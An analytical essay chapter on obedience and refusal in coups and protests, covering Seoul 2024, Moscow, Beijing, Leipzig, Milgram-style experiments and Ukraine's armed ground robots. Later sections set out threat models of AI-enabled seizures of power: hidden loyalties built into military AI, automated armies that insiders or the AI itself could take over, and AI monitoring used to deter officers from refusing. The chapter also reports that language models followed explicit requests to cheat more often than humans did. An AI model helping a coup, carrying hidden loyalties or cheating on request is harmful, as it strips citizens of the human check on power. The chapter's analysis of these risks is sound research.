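Some officers were unwilling in all three capitals, but leaders had different amounts of time to replace them, which better explains the different results. Yoon had about two and a half hours before the vote and the Soviet plotters had three days, whereas China's leaders had more than two weeks between Xu's refusal and the assault. The British government likewise used its nine months of preparation to find substitutes for strikers. A soldier who refuses at the decisive moment therefore has much more leverage than one who refuses early.

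### When armies defect

Soldiers or police defect when they refuse to carry out orders, whether openly, passively or by changing sides. *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), by the political scientist Zoltan Barany, compares cases including Iran in 1979, China and eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. Barany considers the army, the state, the protesters and foreign influences, and gives a lot of weight to whether the army is united and whether its generals see the government as legitimate. He also considers how clearly the government instructs them. Vague or oral orders, like those in Moscow and the one to Xu, leave a commander to take the blame.

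Barany thinks that a revolution seldom succeeds if the army is determined to stop it, although the army's support does not guarantee success. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found statistical evidence compatible with this view in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Security forces defected in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and were much more likely to defect when a campaign was large.

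These figures show that many nonviolent campaigns won without large defections. They don't measure how much defection contributes to success, because soldiers also change sides when they see that the government is about to fall.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, Naunihal Singh explains the outcomes mainly by officers' guesses about who will win. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers and not ending up on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize the broadcasting station to make their victory look inevitable. They want to create common knowledge, in which every officer believes the plotters have won and knows that the other officers believe it too. Attempts led by top commanders succeeded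 about two-thirds of the time and those led by junior ranks less than a third, partly because generals can call meetings and speak for the whole army.

The Soviet plotters held top government posts but still failed, because they did not look likely to win. The hands of their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, shook visibly at their televised press conference, and the evening news showed Yeltsin standing on a tank.

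Actual sentences can illustrate Singh's logic. Colonel Kim received 12 years for obeying orders in an operation that failed, and General Xu received five for refusing to take part in one that succeeded. Suppose an officer faces those two penalties, cares about nothing else, and thinks the operation has a probability *p* of succeeding. The expected sentence is 12 × (1 − *p*) years for obeying and 5 × *p* years for refusing, so obeying is the better choice only if *p* is above 12/17, or about 71%. Real officers also care about their comrades, careers and consciences, and the two penalties come from very different countries. But the calculation shows why the same officer might obey at first and refuse days later if the operation seemed less likely to succeed.

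### Experiments with a human in charge

Unlike these cases, laboratory experiments can isolate how people respond to an instruction when little depends on guessing who will win. In the best-known experiments, at Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, rising in 30 steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Milgram then varied the arrangement.

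| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% |
| Volunteer does a minor task while someone else gives the shocks | 93% |
| Experimenter gives instructions by telephone | 21% |
| An ordinary person, not the experimenter, gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other "volunteers" refuse first | 10% |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 0% |

Most groups had only 20 or 40 people, but the differences between them are very large. Some people who took orders by telephone gave the weakest shock while telling the experimenter they were increasing the voltage, much as soldiers in Seoul appeared to carry out a mission while holding back.

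Later researchers could not ethically repeat the full procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, and 70% of the 40 people in his main version were ready to continue. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a shorter procedure with ten buttons, and 90% of 80 people pressed them all. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) checked Milgram's records and found that people who believed the shocks were real obeyed less often. Milgram's percentages may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

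### Experiments with a machine in charge

Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave 27 people a deliberately tedious job, renaming computer files by hand, and had either a person or a small humanoid robot urge them on whenever they wanted to stop. After 80 minutes, 86% of those supervised by the person were still working, compared with 46% of those supervised by the robot. Konrad Maj and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in a similar task, where 75% obeyed a person and 63% obeyed a robot, although participants worked more slowly for the robot.

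In a 2023 study, Doliński's group also put a robot in charge of the shortened Milgram procedure, and 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons whether a robot or a person told them to. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference when obedience was that high in both groups, but the robot did not provoke mass refusal.

In the most relevant workplace evidence, people followed unethical instructions less often when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they did not think of the AI as having a mind. Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott (2023) found this in four experiments with 1,701 people in total, using instructions such as ones that would discriminate against some employees.

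People may still defer to a machine that only advises them. In two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), 558 people looked briefly at images of targets and decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other, even though the researchers had shown them images of the civilians they might kill.

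Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied people who give instructions to AI, in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. People reported die rolls for money, and about 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. Only 12–16% stayed honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. When explicitly asked to cheat fully, language models generally complied much more often than human agents did.

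None of these studies involved serving soldiers or police. The participants earned a small sum for about an hour, could leave without punishment, and had no comrades beside them, no training in the law of armed conflict and no crowd shouting at them. Tasks such as renaming files and misreporting dice rolls are also far less serious than firing on a protest. Military discipline might make obedience more common than in a laboratory, while the prospect of killing people and standing trial for it might make it less common. The experiments are better evidence of which arrangements raise or lower obedience than of how many soldiers would obey.

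### Orders that start with an AI system

An AI-run institution could give orders to a platoon through its usual commander instead of a robot. The reluctance that Lanz and colleagues found would then matter little, because the soldiers would be taking orders from someone they knew who had lawful authority. The commander might have received the order from a general, who had approved a plan that an AI staff system recommended. Holbrook's results suggest that people in the general's position would often accept such a recommendation even when it contradicted their own first judgement.

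Nobody in this chain has to intend the result. A minister could ask for "order around parliament tonight", and the software could turn that into an instruction to close the gates. Köbis's experiments suggest that people find it easier to ask for misconduct when they can state a vague goal like this. Yoon, by contrast, had to tell a general in plain words to drag people out, and the general later repeated those words in court.

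AI could also divide the work so that few people see its purpose. In Seoul one group guarded gates, another flew helicopters and a third looked for the locations of 14 people. Milgram's figure of 93% suggests how readily people will take part when somebody else performs the final act. But an operation against civilians usually has a final act, such as pulling a lawmaker out of her seat, and whoever performs it can see what it is, however innocent the earlier steps looked. Division of labour is therefore most dangerous when the earlier steps cause most of the harm. For example, police might lock a gate and keep out enough lawmakers that a vote fails for lack of a quorum.

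Monitoring would make passive refusal harder. Colonel Cho could stop his reinforcements at a bridge because nobody was tracking them on a map and demanding an explanation. If a quiet refusal had a one in five chance of detection, the expected penalty for refusing in the calculation based on the two prison sentences would fall from five years to one, and an officer should obey only if the operation's chance of success was above 12/13, or about 92%. Cameras, location data and software that detects every delay would bring that threshold back down to 71%. They would also give a distant commander some of the influence that the experimenter in Milgram's study had when he was in the room rather than on the telephone. And if officers knew that software was monitoring their messages, they could not safely ask each other what they planned to do.

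Even if a system had detected Cho's delay within a minute, the government would have had to find another unit and get it to the Assembly before 1 am, with no guarantee that its commander would be more willing. Such monitoring would work if only a few officers hesitated, but if many did, the government would mostly just learn how widespread the hesitation was.

China's leaders spent days persuading their troops in 1989. An AI system could give each soldier an argument adapted to his or her background within minutes, but researchers disagree about how much this would help. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent when it was given some facts about the participant. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, and found that personalising the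 message increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Filling the message with factual claims worked much better, although the most persuasive models also made more false claims. Both studies measured opinions on political questions, which are much easier to change than a soldier's willingness to shoot.

### Reasons to refuse

Several of the same changes could make soldiers less obedient. Soldiers who know that software can imitate a president's voice have reason to distrust an order given by telephone, and an officer who wants to delay can cite the risk of a faked call. The order to General Xu and many of Yoon's orders were oral. Requiring proof of who issued an order and on what authority would slow down an illegal operation, but it would not hinder a president who signed the illegal order himself.

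People who doubt that an order is legitimate are most likely to refuse it when another authority gives the opposite instruction. All of Milgram's volunteers stopped when two experimenters disagreed. In Seoul the Assembly's vote had a similar effect, because after 1 am a soldier who stayed was defying parliament as well as the crowd. Soviet officers could likewise turn to Yeltsin, an elected president. This protection depends on institutions whose work is mainly reading, writing and speaking. If AI systems already drafted the laws, advised the judges and wrote the lawmakers' briefings, soldiers who distrusted an order might find no independent body to confirm their doubts.

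The law could also give soldiers clearer grounds for refusal. Germany's law on soldiers forbids them to obey an order that would involve committing a crime. South Korea's current statute simply requires soldiers to obey their superiors' orders in the course of duty. In June 2026 the defence ministry was preparing to add a right to refuse unlawful orders, according to Segye Ilbo's *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토* (2026), but soldiers would usually have to raise an objection first so that someone could assess whether the order was lawful. That seems reasonable for ordinary disputes but much too slow for a night like 3 December. A soldier's own AI legal adviser could give the kind of opinion that military lawyers gave the counterintelligence officers, and do so within seconds, provided that the people giving the orders did not control it.

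Cognitive automation may be most dangerous where it replaces the people between the president and the soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to favor AI officials partly because they do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. The airspace controller, the military lawyers and the deputy intelligence chief all slowed Yoon down, and their work consisted of thinking and communicating. An AI system in the controller's place might also have refused clearance if its rules required a stated purpose, but whoever could change the rules could have removed that requirement. A government could automate all these posts without robots. It would then depend on the soldiers at the door, who would have less time to think and fewer officers willing to delay on their behalf, and it would have a strong reason to replace them with armed machines.

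## Armed robots in the war in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine has seen the largest use of armed machines. Ukraine adopted them because it was short of soldiers, not to get around soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often had only 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 km of front. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation.

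These men left or stayed away one at a time, much as English peasants left their manors after the Black Death, and their absence made the remaining soldiers more valuable. The government offered some recruits better terms, including large bonuses for volunteers aged 18 to 24, but it could also buy machines, which medieval landlords could not do.

### Missions and casualties

Ukraine's ground robots are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that people drive by remote control. They can cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine is building them "by the tens of thousands".

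The defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, most of them simple supply runs (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The number rose only slightly in November, to 31,769, bringing the year's total to 203,019, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Units earn points towards equipment for each successful mission, so they have a reason to report as many as possible, but specialists at Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, check the records.

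Defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, cited in Washington Technology, estimates that robots do 80% of supply and evacuation work at the front. The Lowy Institute reports that a Ukrainian colonel gave a figure of 70% for his brigade.

The share of casualties that drones cause is harder to establish. The Ukrainian military's news agency attributes 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October to drones (ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026)). For November, the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's military drone branch, reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers (Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026)). Ukraine's General Staff put all Russian losses that month at 68,104 killed and wounded (UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*). Those figures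 would put this branch's share alone at about 29%, but the two bodies count separately, other Ukrainian units also fly drones, and armies tend to overstate enemy losses.

Ukrainian tallies sometimes contradict each other. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine says these losses have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again, so an army may still need people for work it has already automated. Bad weather can also create this need. When Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

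### Two operations without infantry

In 2025 a robot with a machine gun defended a road junction for 45 days, according to Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Its operator, about 10 km away, fired when aerial drones confirmed a threat. Mykola Zinkevych, an officer of the corps, said that only the robot was at the position. But it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

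In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned systems had captured an enemy position by themselves for the first time. The Deccan Herald links his claim to an assault in the Kharkiv region the previous summer, which Zinkevych commanded. Ukraine had already lost soldiers trying to storm the trench. This time it sent remote-controlled vehicles carrying explosives, supported by an aerial drone. After one vehicle blew itself up, two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak, who thought the position was probably small and secondary but that the war might be undergoing "a significant shift".

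Both accounts come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in selling weapons and impressing allies. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian reports of a larger attack in autumn 2026, in which Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman. Russian drones defeated them, but Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine can build more. After losing 28 soldiers in a failed assault, a commander may find that the next 28 are unwilling to go, a problem that does not arise with robots.

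Robots also work alongside infantry. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donbas, they broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for soldiers (The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026)). The Deccan Herald reports that even after robots clear a trench by themselves, soldiers have to go there to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

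### The people who run the robots

The Decoder points out that unmanned robots are not necessarily autonomous. Several groups of people could still stop a force like this one, some much faster than others.

| People | What they do | If all of them refused |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Drive the robots and decide when to fire | The robots would stop at once |
| Aerial drone crews | Find targets and watch the ground | Operators would see much less |
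| Mechanics and soldiers who service robots | Repair, reload and change batteries | Most robots would stop within a day or two |
| Planners and commanders | Choose targets and coordinate units | Current missions could continue, but new ones would be difficult |
| Manufacturers and parts suppliers | Replace destroyed robots | The force would shrink over weeks |
| Communications providers | Carry video and commands | Robots that depend on the network would stop at once |

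Communications providers may have the most leverage relative to how few of them there are. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut its Starlink satellite service in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, one supplier interrupted an army's operations without persuading any soldiers to disobey.

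RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that remote control does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although an operator survives when the robot is destroyed. According to the Lowy Institute, Third Army Corps commander Andriy Biletskyi forecasts that units which use ground robots well could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. Both could be right, since infantry are only part of an army and robots create jobs for operators and mechanics behind the front. Washington Technology adds that one soldier may be able to control several robots as they become more autonomous.

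Moving soldiers away from the front also changes the conditions under which they might refuse orders. The Deccan Herald reported that the operators in an attack on a Russian-held school in Kupiansk worked from a distant city. Beijing's residents could argue with the soldiers in 1989, but a crowd facing a robot may not know where its operator is. Stalling is also harder to hide, because an operator's video and commands pass through a network that can record them. But an operator in a safe room is under less pressure to shoot in self-defence, and may have more time to ask a colleague or a lawyer whether an order is legal.

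### Why force could be automated before production

A machine that guards a gate has to see, move a little and aim, while one that repairs a power line has to find a fault, reach it, and handle cables and tools without causing another fault. The repair also has to last, whereas the robot at the trench did its job by blowing itself up. Armed machines can also deter people without firing, because most people will stay away from a gate where they expect to be shot. A government might therefore be able to replace many of its soldiers with fairly crude machines long before it could replace its electricians.

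Workers would lose leverage if the need for soldiers fell before the need for workers. Jamaica's enslaved workers in 1831 and Iraq's oil workers in 1948 did work that their rulers needed, but armed men defeated them. If rulers needed fewer soldiers, workers could still stop the economy, but they would have less hope that the soldiers sent against them would refuse orders.

The war in Ukraine only partly supports this prediction. Ground robots there mostly carry supplies, which is closer to production than to coercion. RAND also notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks get stuck, and that jamming, weather or terrain can cut the radio link between a robot and its operator. Robots have some autonomous functions, such as highlighting enemy positions, but mostly cannot drive themselves across a battlefield. UNITED24 Media published a photograph of soldiers helping a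 robot that had driven onto sand.

However, a foreign army is a much harder opponent than a crowd of civilians. Protesters can block a small vehicle or cover its camera, but few have jammers or explosive drones. City streets are also easier to drive on than a shelled field. A government might therefore be able to close a square in its own capital with robots too weak to hold a trench against Russia.

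### What occupation and policing require

Besides closing a square, occupying troops and police have to search homes, question witnesses, guard prisoners and judge whether someone running towards them is attacking or asking for help. In a 1995 study of past operations, James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, suggested that restoring order in a hostile area could take about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 for a city of a million. If robots cut that number by 80%, the reduction Biletskyi imagines for front-line infantry, the city would still need 4,000 people, who could refuse orders, though a government could find 4,000 loyal people more easily than 20,000.

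Police use robots mainly to look at things and to keep officers away from danger. Bomb squads send remote-controlled vehicles to inspect suspicious packages, and some forces send walking robots into buildings where a gunman may be hiding. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 so that officers can see what is happening before they arrive. The drone can follow a suspect, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

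Police have been able to kill by remote control since at least 2016, when officers in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had murdered five of their colleagues. San Francisco's elected supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots in this way in emergencies, but reversed the decision a week later after protests, so the obstacle there was political. Dexterity matters more for arrests, because it is difficult even for trained people to handcuff a struggling person without badly injuring them.

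Haiti shows that a government can have the power to kill without having control. A government task force began attacking gangs with explosive drones in 2025 because the police were too weak to enter much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. One strike that September killed at least eight children. At the end of the year, gangs still held most of the city. The drones could kill gang members but not patrol a street afterwards or reopen a police station.

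A government that already ran its country would have an easier task than Haiti's police. It could use desk work to freeze protesters' bank accounts or stop their benefit payments, and send people only to arrest those who persisted. Armed machines could keep crowds away from important buildings. Cognitive automation and simple robots could together replace a lot of policing, although neither could do so alone.

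### Automated forces and seizures of power

Seizing power may take much less force than occupying a country. During the 2024 martial law attempt in Seoul, dragging lawmakers out of parliament would have required many people willing to do it, but armed robots at the gates could have kept the lawmakers from entering.

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who could stop them by refusing. AI that could replace these helpers would remove that check. The report describes three sources of danger. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is far better than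 anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Seizing power would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

Suppose a plan needs 100 people, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the plan needs only ten people, the chance is about 60%. In reality, refusals are not independent, because plotters choose people they trust and officers watch what others do, but a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

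Davidson and his co-authors propose several safeguards. Military AI should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors should check it for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military systems from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of them to seize power. More than one institution should have access to the most capable AI.

Buying robots from several suppliers could give false reassurance. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a country has three robot fleets from three companies, and any one fleet could stop a coup. If all three rely on the same satellite network, plotters need to control only that network, whereas with separate networks they would have to neutralise every fleet.

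A rule that AI must refuse unlawful orders would last only until someone retrained the system. Until then, the AI might refuse more reliably than a frightened officer, because it would have no career to protect and no reason to guess which side would win.

One objection is that robots still need too many people for any of this to be urgent. Evidence from Ukraine supports this for now, since its operators and mechanics could stop its robots within days. But the argument requires only that far fewer people need to cooperate, and greater autonomy would make that so. Another objection is that plotters would be taking an enormous risk, because with few human soldiers they would have little protection if the AI kept power for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use loyal machines to crush uprisings, but also that enemies or insiders could take control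 of an automated army. Human armies are less vulnerable to such a takeover, since a hacker cannot make 10,000 soldiers change sides overnight. These dangers might deter a cautious ruler, but a ruler who expected to lose power anyway might accept them.

A government that limits its military AI may fear losing a war to one that does not, and Ukraine had an urgent reason to automate that was unrelated to controlling its own citizens. A later government with different aims could still use an army built for such reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should therefore want even its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons. Governments would have to verify that those people could stop an attack, which is much harder than counting robots.

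## Leipzig in 1989: how people learn that others will act

Armed robots would remove a limit that the philosopher David Hume thought every ruler faced. He argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so a government survives only through what people believe. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

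La Boétie, a young Frenchman, had raised the same puzzle around 1548 in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He asked why a million people would serve a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him", and he thought they could free themselves simply by refusing to serve.

Hume's essay better explains why they usually don't. One man's strength does not reach far, he wrote, and the rest of a tyrant's power depends on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Someone who hates the ruler will still obey if she expects her neighbours to report her and the police to arrest her. She would go to prison if she refused alone, but the state could not imprison a million people. Each person's refusal is safe only if enough others refuse too, and nobody can be sure in advance that they will.

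### Thirteen Mondays

East Germans faced this problem for 36 years. In June 1953 about 500,000 of them revolted, and Soviet tanks helped crush the revolt. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), mass demonstrations were then unheard of until autumn 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row.

The marches grew out of prayers for peace held at St Nicholas' Church at five o'clock every Monday. On 25 September police blocked the streets around the church, so the crowd went another way and marched along the city's ring road for the first time. The police were apparently too surprised to intervene, according to the Leipzig Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. Most of the later figures come from a two-volume history, *Die Friedliche Revolution in Leipzig*.

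| Monday in 1989 | Usual estimate | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | |
| 2 October | 20,000 | |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 124,500–166,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 | |
| 23 October | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 30 October | 300,000 | |
| 6 November | 500,000 | More than 300,000 |
| 13 November | 150,000 | |
| 20 and 27 November | 200,000 | |
| 4, 11 and 18 December | 150,000 | |

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, between the largest march and the sharp fall that followed it.

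These counts are unreliable. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced the well-known figure of 70,000 to four activists in a church office, whom journalists were pressing for a number. One guessed 50,000, another 90,000, and they settled on the midpoint. In later weeks a contact in Berlin told them there had to be more people than the Monday before. Opp and a colleague measured the area the crowd had filled, 41,500 square metres, and estimated from photographs that three or four people stood on each square metre, which gives the higher estimate in the table. In a 1990 survey, 26% of Leipzig residents said they had taken part that day. People may exaggerate their part in a successful revolution, but that would not affect the estimate from photographs, so 70,000 is probably much too low. The figure of 500,000 for 6 November looks too high, since Leipzig had only 530,000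 inhabitants.

### The decision on 9 October

The government meant to stop the march of 9 October. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a letter in which a factory militia commander threatened the protesters. The authorities had commissioned the letter. East Germany's leaders had also publicly defended the killings in Beijing that June. Hertle describes the plan in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. About 8,000 police, militiamen, soldiers and state security troops were to keep a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they were to split it, surround the parts and arrest the leaders. Another 5,000 party members and officials were told to argue with the crowd.

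The police had expected up to 50,000 people. Far more came, and they began to march between 6:15 and 6:30 pm. At 6:35 the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's approval to have his men act only to protect themselves. The acting party leader in Leipzig, Helmut Hackenberg, then ordered the police to take no action unless the crowd attacked. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, but the marchers had already passed it by the time Krenz called back.

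Accounts differ about who deserves the credit. The Museum in der Runden Ecke emphasises that Hackenberg used his own authority to revoke the order to act because the national leader, Erich Honecker, could not be reached. Hertle gives the ministry in Berlin a larger part. Both agree that the size of the crowd decided the matter. The officials had only minutes to respond to it, whereas China's leaders had two weeks to replace reluctant troops.

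The marchers also faced a weaker force than the plan assumed. The militiamen were factory workers whom the state had armed to defend it against people like their colleagues. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength, and five other companies had between 40% and 58% of their men. Hertle reports that half of the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides.

The marchers won without a strike. They demonstrated in the evening and could go to work the next day, although thousands of other East Germans were permanently withdrawing their labour by leaving for the West. The 1989 protests succeeded where the 1953 uprising had failed because the Soviet army, which intervened in 1953, stayed in its barracks. Coordination on the scale of Leipzig would probably not have been enough against troops willing to shoot.

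### Turnout as information

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann analysed 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others have already done. People who marched in September 1989 could lose their jobs or spend several months in prison, so marching revealed how much they disliked the government. People who had stayed at home could see the turnout and revise their view of the government and of their neighbours.

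In her account, a protest's political effect depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations. A march of 5,000 was a shock in a country with almost no protests, while a march of 150,000 in December was a decline from earlier marches. Moderates' participation matters most because a government can dismiss known dissidents as people who would protest against anything.

Lohmann's later essay shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose that ten people want to replace a government and will succeed if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each person. Taking part has a cost between 0 and 1, which differs from person to person and which only that person knows. It is worth joining if the cost is lower than the chance that one's own participation will be decisive, which happens when exactly two of the other nine join. If everyone joins whenever their cost is below some cut-off *c*,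 the cut-off has to satisfy:

36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*

This has three solutions: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. With the first, nobody revolts. With the second, the chance that three or more people revolt is about 0.5%, and with the third it is about 57%. The people, the costs and the government are the same in all three cases, which differ only in what people expect each other to do.

Lohmann used the example against Opp and his co-authors, who had argued in an earlier book that East Germans marched because they overestimated their own influence, which the ten people in her example do not do. She acknowledged that very large crowds are harder to explain this way, because one person among 100,000 is almost never decisive.

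### One person's threshold

A simpler model leaves out what people could lose by joining a protest and uses only the number of others each person needs to see join first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a threshold. If ten workers have thresholds from 0 to 9, one at each number, the first walks out whatever the others do, the second follows because one person is out, the third because two are, and so on until all ten have walked out.

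Suppose the first worker's threshold rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because she has just had a child. She and the second worker are now each waiting for one other person to walk out, so nobody does. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a pollster would find the two groups almost identical.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and everyone joins the protest. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the protest stops at one participant. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) compares the original group with a far more committed one, in which everyone needs to see just one other person join. The more committed group never starts because nobody will go first.

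Real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes join too early or drop out. In one version of their model, someone in a group of 100 who is one person short of her threshold still has a 45% chance of joining. This small amount of randomness makes the outcome much less fragile, because when nobody else's threshold has been met, somebody usually joins anyway. It can also start protests that have no committed instigator. An institution that detected and punished the first few people to act would prevent many of these chance early moves.

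### Hidden preferences and common knowledge

People cannot see each other's thresholds, and under a dictatorship they have reason to hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification. People who dislike their government pretend otherwise while the opposition seems weak, which makes the opposition seem even weaker. If it then appears to grow even slightly, people who were waiting can join it, and a government that looked secure can collapse within weeks. Kuran published this just before the revolutions in eastern Europe, which surprised their leaders and many of their participants.

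Learning that many others are unhappy may not be enough unless it also becomes common knowledge. The political scientist Michael Chwe describes an experiment in Mexico with a radio soap opera that challenged violence against women. The program changed attitudes when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where they knew others were listening, but not when they heard it alone.

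The Monday marches worked like the loudspeaker, since everyone on the ring road could see the crowd and knew that the others could too. Outside Leipzig people depended on reports, and the activists' invented figure may have had more influence there than the true one. *9 October in Leipzig* credits West German television with spreading the news around the country. But the political scientist Holger Kern (2011) compared districts with and without West German reception and found no sign that television made protests spread faster. Telephone calls, travellers and East Germany's own media may have been enough to spread the news.

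Knowing that others will act can also make people stay at home. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2020), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, told some of a European party's volunteers how much canvassing their colleagues planned. Active supporters who were told this planned 1.1 fewer days of canvassing than the control group, which averaged 3.4. Similarly, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) found that Hong Kong students became less likely to join an annual march in 2016 when they learned that more of their classmates would attend. Canvassing is safe and the 2016 march was fairly safe, so other people's presence did little to protect anyone. Where the main fear is acting alone, as in Leipzig or during an illegal strike, expecting a larger crowd should make people more likely to join. But a union that exaggerates its support before a safe protest may lose participants.

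### What workers under an AI-run institution would need to know

East Germans already knew who ruled them, but manual workers under an AI-run institution would first have to notice that influence had moved. Drivers would still have the same employer, voters would still get the same ballot paper, and ministers would still sign the documents. Each worker would see only a small part of the change. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* describes a simulation in which societies consistently underestimate the potential for political change when people move around less. Workers who get their tasks from an app and seldom meet each other might make the same mistake. If they also got their news from personal AI assistants, each might read a different summary and not know what the others had read.

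Protesters against AI control would then have to agree on a demand. The Leipzig crowds could ask for free elections and the right to travel, which almost everyone wanted and the government could grant. A demand to put people back in charge of a ministry would be more divisive if the AI paid pensions on time and the officials it replaced had not. Dock workers might want limits on machines while patients wanted more AI doctors.

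Finally, they would need to expect others to join them at a particular time. Leipzig had a fixed hour and place every week, and in 1989 it had a rigged local election in May and the state's fortieth anniversary on 7 October. Gradual disempowerment has no such date. If an employer cuts pay by 12% overnight, everyone is angry at once. If it cuts pay by 1% a month for a year, some people will object in March and others in October, when the first group may have given up. A union can solve this problem by choosing the date itself, as the American dockers can when their contract expires in September 2030.

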